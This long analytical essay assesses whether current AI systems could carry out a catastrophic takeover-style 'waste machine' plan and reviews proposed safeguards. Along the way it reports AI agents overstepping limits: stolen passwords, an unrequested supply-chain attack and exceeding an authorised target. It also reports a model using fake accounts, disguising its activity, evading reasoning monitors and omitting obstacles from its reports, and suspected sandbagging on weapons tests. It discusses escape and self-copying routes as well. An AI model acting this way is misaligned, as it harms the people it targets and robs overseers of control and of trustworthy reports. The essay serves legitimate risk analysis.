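Agents do worse on real work than on METR's benchmark. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives figures that OpenAI published in November. The company's coding agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. On METR's benchmark, an older model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 16 hours.

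Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at 80 per cent success instead. He puts the length of task at which agents reach that rate at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's number for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might finish the same job up to ten times faster. That doesn't fully explain Naam's results, which show gaps of more than thirty times. OpenAI adds that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, so the figures don't measure ability alone.

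The averages also hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic researchers told METR that AI mainly assists their work and seldom contributes fully autonomously. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

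A plan to wipe out humanity would take years, and it would be a different kind of task even for a model that could work reliably for weeks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists features of real work that METR acknowledges its original tasks lacked. No other agent competed with the model or had to cooperate with it. Few of the tasks required it to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalized mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and the goal can change along the way. The benchmark is still useful evidence, because a model that couldn't finish a day's programming would be a poor candidate for anything longer, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that it gives us almost no information. But the missing features are the ones that matter most for the waste machine, because governments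 would oppose it and its mistakes would alert them.

An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour step will almost certainly succeed if it can try ten times and failure has no consequences (1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9 per cent). But if a single failure would expose the plan, the agent has to succeed at every step the first time. A working year of 2,000 hours contains 125 such steps. Even an agent with a 99 per cent chance at each would get through the year only 28 per cent of the time (0.99^125), and through ten years about four times in a million.

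Real plans can tolerate more errors than this, since an agent could catch some errors and repair them before anyone else notices. No one has measured how well current models do that over months while people are trying to stop them.

A METR test offers some evidence of what agents achieve with more resources. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, then compared their progress with what the same improvement would cost in human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported in July that the models achieved more for the money than people did only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. Newer models may do much better. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a "huge jump" on a related test in OpenAI's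 documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra.

### Memory and learning

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it doesn't get better at a project over three years the way a person does. Whatever it finds out on the job has to fit into the text it is currently processing or into notes it can read later.

Analysts at the research firm Forrester called GPT-6 Astra an early form of general intelligence, citing learning as one reason. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that they conceded the learning they had seen was confined to a single session. Memory also depends heavily on the software around a model. According to the same article, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, when it could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent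 with software that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) claims that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single thread, though this is the impression of enthusiastic early testers rather than a measurement. The Hugging Face attack has already shown that a project can outlast any one agent if the agents leave good notes. On this evidence, current systems partly meet the memory requirement. The models that companies sell do not make lasting improvements from experience without further training by the developer.

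### Digital reach

Current models come closest to meeting the scenario's requirements in hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework, and later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Outside testers broadly agree that these models are very capable. According to thezvi, the UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the strongest models for hacking, though the contractor Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

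The Institute has also observed models in simulated networks. The Next Web reported in September that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off, carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, tampering with software its targets relied on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside its task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent.

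OpenAI's own test, built after the Hugging Face incident, suggests the opposite. It measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The two tests used different situations, and probably different versions of Astra, so both results can be correct. Together they suggest that we can predict little about a model's behaviour on one test of restraint from a score of zero on another.

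Current models have digital reach in the sense that they can break into well-run organisations, but they are still some way from commanding every network on Earth. Copying a company's data doesn't give an intruder control of its machinery, and defenders can disconnect a system once they discover the intrusion. OpenAI also plans to limit the version with fewer refusals to a small group of approved users, though this does little about the company's own agents, which ran without such refusals in July.

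### Winning helpers and keeping secrets

A machine without robots would need people to act for it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a study by researchers at the Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Current systems can therefore persuade people in conversation, and they do it better than trained people. The scenario would require more than this. Someone who gives money to a good cause risks little and has no reason to regret it, but the waste machine's helpers would have to do dangerous work for a long time, either without understanding its purpose or despite understanding it. Splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces might solve this problem, but no study has tested whether an AI could keep such an operation running.

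In the closest real case, Mythos used fake accounts during the Institute's testing. Fourie adds that it tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. Someone challenged it, and the Institute found out even though Mythos tried to make its earlier activity look harmless.

Newer models may be harder to catch. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and it shows more signs of knowing when someone is evaluating it. It is also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. But the scenario requires hiding an industrial project from every government for years, which is much harder than hiding one step from one monitor, so current systems meet the secrecy requirement partly at most.

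### Running without an operator

An AI could survive without its operator in a weak sense or a strong one. In the weak sense, it would copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control and keep paying for or stealing them, while people still ran the power stations. In the strong sense, it would keep running after there were no people left.

The AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills a model would need to copy itself, and models have demonstrated a number of them in controlled environments. The Institute cautions that this doesn't mean a model could complete the whole process under real conditions, where companies check customers' identities and close suspicious accounts. The model would also need to obtain its own parameters, which developers guard as their most valuable property. The threat analysis for GPT-6.2 Astra covers the possibility that research agents could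 obtain passwords or model parameters, so OpenAI at least considers this route worth defending against.

OpenAI's agents kept running for days in July because the company hadn't noticed, not because they had somewhere else to run. Current systems partly meet the weak form of the survival requirement, and the strong form depends on physical industry.

### Weapons, robots and power

Of the physical means an AI might use, researchers have done the most to measure AI's contribution to biological and chemical weapons. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 5.2 per cent of laboratory novices who had help from AI models succeeded on the main measure, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who did not. The trial could have missed a modest benefit because so few people in either group succeeded, and it tested models from mid-2025.

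Later judgments rest on tests of knowledge and on expert opinion. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical, and has begun to prepare for a model that reaches Critical. Outside evaluators disagreed about Astra's progress. One group found large improvements, another found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, which would explain these results but is only a guess.

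Current systems therefore give people only partial help with weapons. In the waste scenario, the AI would have to do the work itself or find someone to do it, and it would still face all the manufacturing difficulties Xing described.

Robots would solve part of this, but the delivery robot in the experiment by Kezin and colleagues existed only in simulation. Models are better at using office software. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well they operate ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. An agent with these skills could order machine parts and book a lorry, but someone would still have to make the parts and load them.

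To outlast humanity, machines would have to do every job that keeps them running. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and each of these depends on mines, refineries, factories and repair crews. Even a production line that runs overnight with nobody in the building needs people to deliver its materials, fix it when it jams and keep the grid working. No company or country has an industrial chain that runs from mine to data centre without people, so current systems don't meet the strong form of the survival requirement. They also lack independent control of weapons and factories on the scale the scenario requires.

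### Loss of control, and the limits of 2025

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, concluded in February that current systems also lacked the capabilities for a less extreme outcome, loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The report describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

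The report came out before Mythos Preview, the Hugging Face attack and Astra, and its qualification about autonomous work is now more out of date than its conclusion. The conclusion still seems right by the report's own definition, since in July OpenAI could shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing.

Even the most alarmed researchers are mostly worried about future systems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected their warnings in November. Cotra expects systems that could "very easily overpower human civilization" to come out of a period in which AI speeds up its own development. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Such a disaster would still leave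 most people alive, and the magazine calls the idea that the government could be overthrown by May an outlier, even among people who worry about extinction.

Sceptics have had to revise their views more. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) argued that AI companies were not very close to building a system that could threaten us. It cited six limits from a report by a professional association of AI researchers: long-term planning and reasoning, generalisation beyond the training data, continual learning, memory, reasoning about causes, and dealing with the physical world.

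Models in use still fail to meet two of the six requirements. They don't learn lastingly from experience, and they depend on people for almost everything physical. They can now plan well enough for a day's programming, but not for projects that take months. Better software around the model has improved memory a great deal.

The other two requirements are harder to judge. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to explore an unknown environment, infer its rules and plan accordingly, so Astra's score is evidence against the claims about generalisation and causes. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra also needed, on average, 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than human players. The test's organisers point out that its puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike the real world. Both limits are weaker than in 2025, but nobody has shown that they are gone.

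Brookings also wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at the level of an ordinary technician. That claim is out of date, because OpenAI's agents now complete a third of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks. The article's most reassuring claims about 2025 concerned desk work, where progress has been fastest, and there has been much less progress on the physical requirements.

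| Requirement | Most relevant evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that outranks people for months or years | Simulated tests of single tasks, 2025–26 | Unmeasured |
| Planning over hours or days | Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success (May 2026); OpenAI's agents, 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks (November 2026) | Partial; strongest in software |
| Planning over years against resistance | No test of this length | Unmeasured |
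| Memory across a long project | GPT-6 Astra with notes and condensed histories (September 2026) | Partial |
| Lasting learning after deployment | GPT-6 Astra, learning within one session (September 2026) | Absent |
| Breaking into computer systems | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both rated Critical by OpenAI (2026) | Present |
| Persuading people in conversation | Study by the Institute and Oxford (June 2026) | Present |
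| Directing unwitting helpers and hiding a large plan | Mythos 5's fake identities; GPT-6.2 Astra's evasion of some monitoring (2026) | Partial |
| Copying itself and running without permission | The Institute's tests of component skills | Partial |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Novice trial with mid-2025 models; GPT-6.2 Astra, rated High by OpenAI (2026) | Partial |
| Independent control of weapons and factories | Robot control in simulation; office software (2026) | Absent |
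| Power, repairs and manufacturing without people | No industrial chain that runs without people | Absent |

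## How could the missing components be supplied or withheld?

A system could gain the components that today's models lack in three ways. Developers can train an ability into a model, engineers can build it in software around the model, and owners can grant it by giving the system money, machines or authority. People could do any of these without intending to create anything like the waste machine.

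### Longer training tasks

Developers already use reinforcement learning to teach models to finish tasks that a computer can check, and OpenAI trained the research model behind the Hugging Face attack to be persistent. Training on longer tasks would improve the planning over weeks and months that step 4 requires. It would also reward a model for following an order until the task ends, which might extend step 1 from hours to months.

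The effect on step 2 depends on how developers score the task. Suppose an agent has a month to cut a simulated city's waste, and only the final tonnage counts. An agent that ignores residents' complaints scores as well as one that deals with them, and perhaps better, because it saves time. Enough training of this kind could lower h, the number of points a model loses for defying people. If the agent lost points for each complaint, training could raise h instead.

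Reinforcement learning also needs feedback. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Nobody can run thousands of ten-year projects to see which work, so a model would have to learn to make decades-long plans by training on shorter or simulated projects.

### Software around the model

Developers can also improve what surrounds a model without changing the model itself, as they did when better memory software raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler describes applications that combine dozens of models, each running only for as long as its task takes. He also describes fleet learning, in which many copies of a system share parameter updates based on what all of them have encountered. Fleet learning could supply the lasting learning that the models on sale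 lack, even though each copy is temporary.

Extra software can make up for unreliability too. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of success at each 16-hour step had only a 28 per cent chance of getting through a working year without a mistake. Suppose a second agent checks each step before it takes effect, catches nine errors in ten and sends the work back. The error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, so the chance of a faultless year rises to about 88 per cent. The chance of ten faultless years rises from about four in a million to 28 per cent. This assumes that the checker doesn't tend to miss the same errors the first agent tends to make, which is doubtful if both run on the same model.

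These additions would mostly help with step 4, but they could also help with step 1 if the software kept repeating the order to the model.

### Money, machines and authority

Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, and colleagues including Cohen use the word "affordances" for the actions open to an AI system (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Internet access alone provides a great many, since a person could now lead an organisation entirely remotely.

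Money can partly substitute for robots. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio suggests that an AI could pay or persuade people to act for it, and that organised criminals would probably do well-paid work without knowing that an AI was paying them.

AI companies have begun to hand over parts of their own research to AI systems. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

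Giving the system access to machines and money would help to complete step 4, and giving it authority could complete step 5 if people gave up the power to overrule it. Neither change requires a research breakthrough. In the worked example, an owner who gave the planner more factories and a bigger budget might raise p from 0.59 to 0.61, past the threshold for Plan B, without changing the model. None of the safety tests that the planner had already passed would then apply.

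### How fast is task length growing?

METR (2026) re-estimated the growth of time horizons in January with a new set of tasks. On these tasks, the 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. On the old tasks, it had doubled every 165 days, or grown between fourfold and fivefold a year. Part of the difference arose because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models, including two versions of GPT-4 (by 35 and 57 per cent), and raised those for recent models, including GPT-5 (by 55 per cent). The choice of tasks therefore affects the trend as well as the individual scores.

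An online post about the update, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A company can multiply its spending on an item many times over only while that item is a small part of its budget.

The slowdown did not seem to have arrived by November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, again about tenfold a year. Models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that pace held, the horizon would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months. At METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months, it would take more than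 three years.

Naam thinks that such extrapolations badly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces. But the 33-fold gap he finds between METR's trend and OpenAI's in-house figure is only about five doublings. If in-house performance improved as fast as performance on METR's benchmark, it would lag by about 18 months.

The rate of improvement therefore matters more than the size of the gap. Naam says OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the delay could be much longer than 18 months. But four months is a short period, and changes in the jobs staff gave the models could hide some of the improvement.

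Gary Marcus's objection that nobody measures 95 or 99 per cent success also affects the timing. The rough estimate of Mythos Preview's 99 per cent horizon was about 10 minutes. If horizons at every success rate doubled every 3.6 months, that figure would take about two years to reach 16 hours. Nobody knows whether horizons at high success rates grow as fast as the 50 per cent horizon.

### AI that develops AI

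These times could shorten if AI speeds up its own development. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but said this figure was very uncertain.

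Anthropic's published estimates were a little lower. It reported a speed-up of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times from the documentation for Opus 5.5. In informal polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

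METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. They leave open how much came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is easier than moving ahead. METR acknowledged that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real progress.

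Zvi's reading is much more alarming. He says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems, less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong or development could hit a bottleneck. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding had changed several times during the investigation.

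OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Automated research could make models better at planning and improve the software around them. It might also speed up robot design, but it would not by itself build an industrial chain that runs without people.

### What the forecasts predict

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave one of the faster forecasts. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI system's successor being built without human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

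The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, published a much slower forecast in June 2026. Its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The Institute's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute also says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

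The two forecasts differ partly because they describe different achievements. An AI that can build its successor might still be a poor teacher or judge. Neither achievement requires the system to do physical work.

They also leave open what the system would pursue. A machine could outperform nine in ten lawyers and accountants and still refuse an order that would kill people. In the worked example, greater general ability tends to raise p, but the waste scenario also requires h to be too small to protect anyone. Clark's forecast is indirectly relevant to h, because if no person took part in building a successor, the previous model would choose the successor's training tasks and scores, and could pass on its own faults.

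### Catastrophe without an agent in the machine

A capable model may not need agency of its own if people supply the aims and plans. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had no aims or strategic plans of its own. Its makers chose the target and worked out how to reach it. People with a much more capable AI could likewise decide when to act and when to hide, and leave the hacking or design work to the model.

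Bengio's FAQ separates this danger from an AI that goes wrong. He asks readers to estimate four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: someone then deliberately orders it to do something catastrophic.
- C: someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: existing defences protect us.

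The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. With invented values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9 for A, B, C and D, the risk is 2.2 per cent. If perfect training reduced the chance of C to zero, the risk would still be 1.5 per cent, because an obedient machine would also obey someone who wanted a catastrophe.

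A deliberate attack of this kind differs from the waste scenario because the attacker already wants the deaths, so describing the goal more carefully wouldn't help. Extinction is also less likely when the attacker wants power, since a ruler needs subjects and presumably hopes to survive.

The waste scenario could still happen without an agentic model if nobody reads the plans. Suppose a company asks a model every morning what would reduce waste most, and a simple program carries out each answer and reports the results. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that users could turn a question-answering system into an agent this way, even by accident. Together, the model and the program search for the best plan and carry it out, even though the model itself only answers questions.

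In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio gives an example much like Russell's climate story. An AI designs a virus that decimates humanity because its instructions did not make clear what counts as harm. If a person had to approve the design first, the plan would probably go no further. The danger in the company's version comes largely from the program that acts without asking for approval.

### An AI that only predicts

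Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a system needs affordances, goals and intelligence to pose such dangers, and that removing any one of them would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only action would be to estimate how probable an answer is.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers might train such a predictor. They would first label the data to separate what people said from what is true. If a company says its plastic is harmless, the data would record only that the company said so, and the predictor would assess separately whether the plastic is harmless. It can then learn from people's words without copying their aims.

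During training, developers would also score the predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of data, and would never select a version because its answers had changed the world in a desirable way. Training an agent to reduce waste is quite different, because the agent succeeds by changing the world.

They then give an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance ≤ C × R

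If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Those values are invented, and the safety of the design depends on the real ones being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a plot needed 20 wrong approvals, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of getting all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. But a single hidden cause could produce all 20 together. They argue that such causes are rare and that training does not reward them, but acknowledge that they have not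 fully solved how to find out what a model internally represents. They also specify what the labelling must achieve, but do not provide a finished method.

If someone asked a perfectly honest predictor which plan would leave the least waste in the year 2200, the correct answer might well be human extinction. People are protected because the predictor has no means of carrying out the plan and no goal that would lead it to do so.

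LawZero also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents. The predictor would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and separate software would block the action if the chance was too high. Suppose an agent proposes dissolving rubbish with a new chemical, and there is a 90 per cent probability that its fumes are harmless and a 10 per cent probability that they are deadly. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would approve the chemical. The predictor would estimate a 10 per cent risk of harm, and the guardrail would block the chemical if its limit was below 10 per cent.

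LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that people build on top of the predictor. The argument therefore wouldn't cover the company in the waste example, which let a program carry out every answer.

### Separate tasks and limited permissions

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler instead proposes dividing the work. AI systems would draft alternative plans, people would choose between them, and other systems would carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources. Further systems would monitor the results. He compares this with how large organisations already run big projects.

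To handle a city's waste, one system might propose three recycling schemes. The council would pick one, and an agent would get the trucks and money for a single district. Plan B could appear among the proposals, but the council would see it, and the district agent would lack the means to carry it out. A system could be very intelligent at each of these jobs without having the whole project as its goal.

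The weak point is the step where people choose. A council that had to approve 500 complicated plans a day might stop reading them, and the planning system could describe a harmful plan in harmless-sounding language. Drexler says his arrangement reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it, and that it doesn't address some kinds of failure.

Owners can also restrict an ordinary agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting its knowledge to one field, its actions to one job, or its planning to a short period. An agent that can only schedule trucks has a p close to zero for Plan B, whatever its goal. These limits work only as well as the security that enforces them, as OpenAI's agents showed when they used stolen passwords. The owner also has to keep the limits in place despite wanting more work from the agent.

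### The commercial objection

The usual objection to these proposals is that agents are more useful, so companies will build them anyway. Bengio largely agrees about the pressure, and told Fortune (2026) that the push to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". His 2025 paper adds that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can fully solve the problem.

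Bengio's practical reply is to offer a predictor that people could use alongside agents or instead of them. It could propose explanations and help design experiments, so research would not always need an agent. According to Wiblin (2026), Bengio now also believes that developers could turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the method would be as sound in practice. They also argue that leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that it could arrive too late. This second criticism is especially serious for the guardrail, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say must be at least as capable as the agent it guards.

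The objection is strongest for step 4, because buyers will pay for an agent that plans well, remembers its work and has access to company accounts. They have much less reason to want one that values its task above their lives or one that they can't switch off. Commercial pressure could still affect steps 2 and 5 if companies reward results carelessly or drop human checks to save time.

Developers can hold a component back, at least for a time. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The companies chose these pauses themselves and could reverse them, and the pauses did not stop progress overall.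 METR estimated that in October, after Anthropic had announced its pause, Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate.
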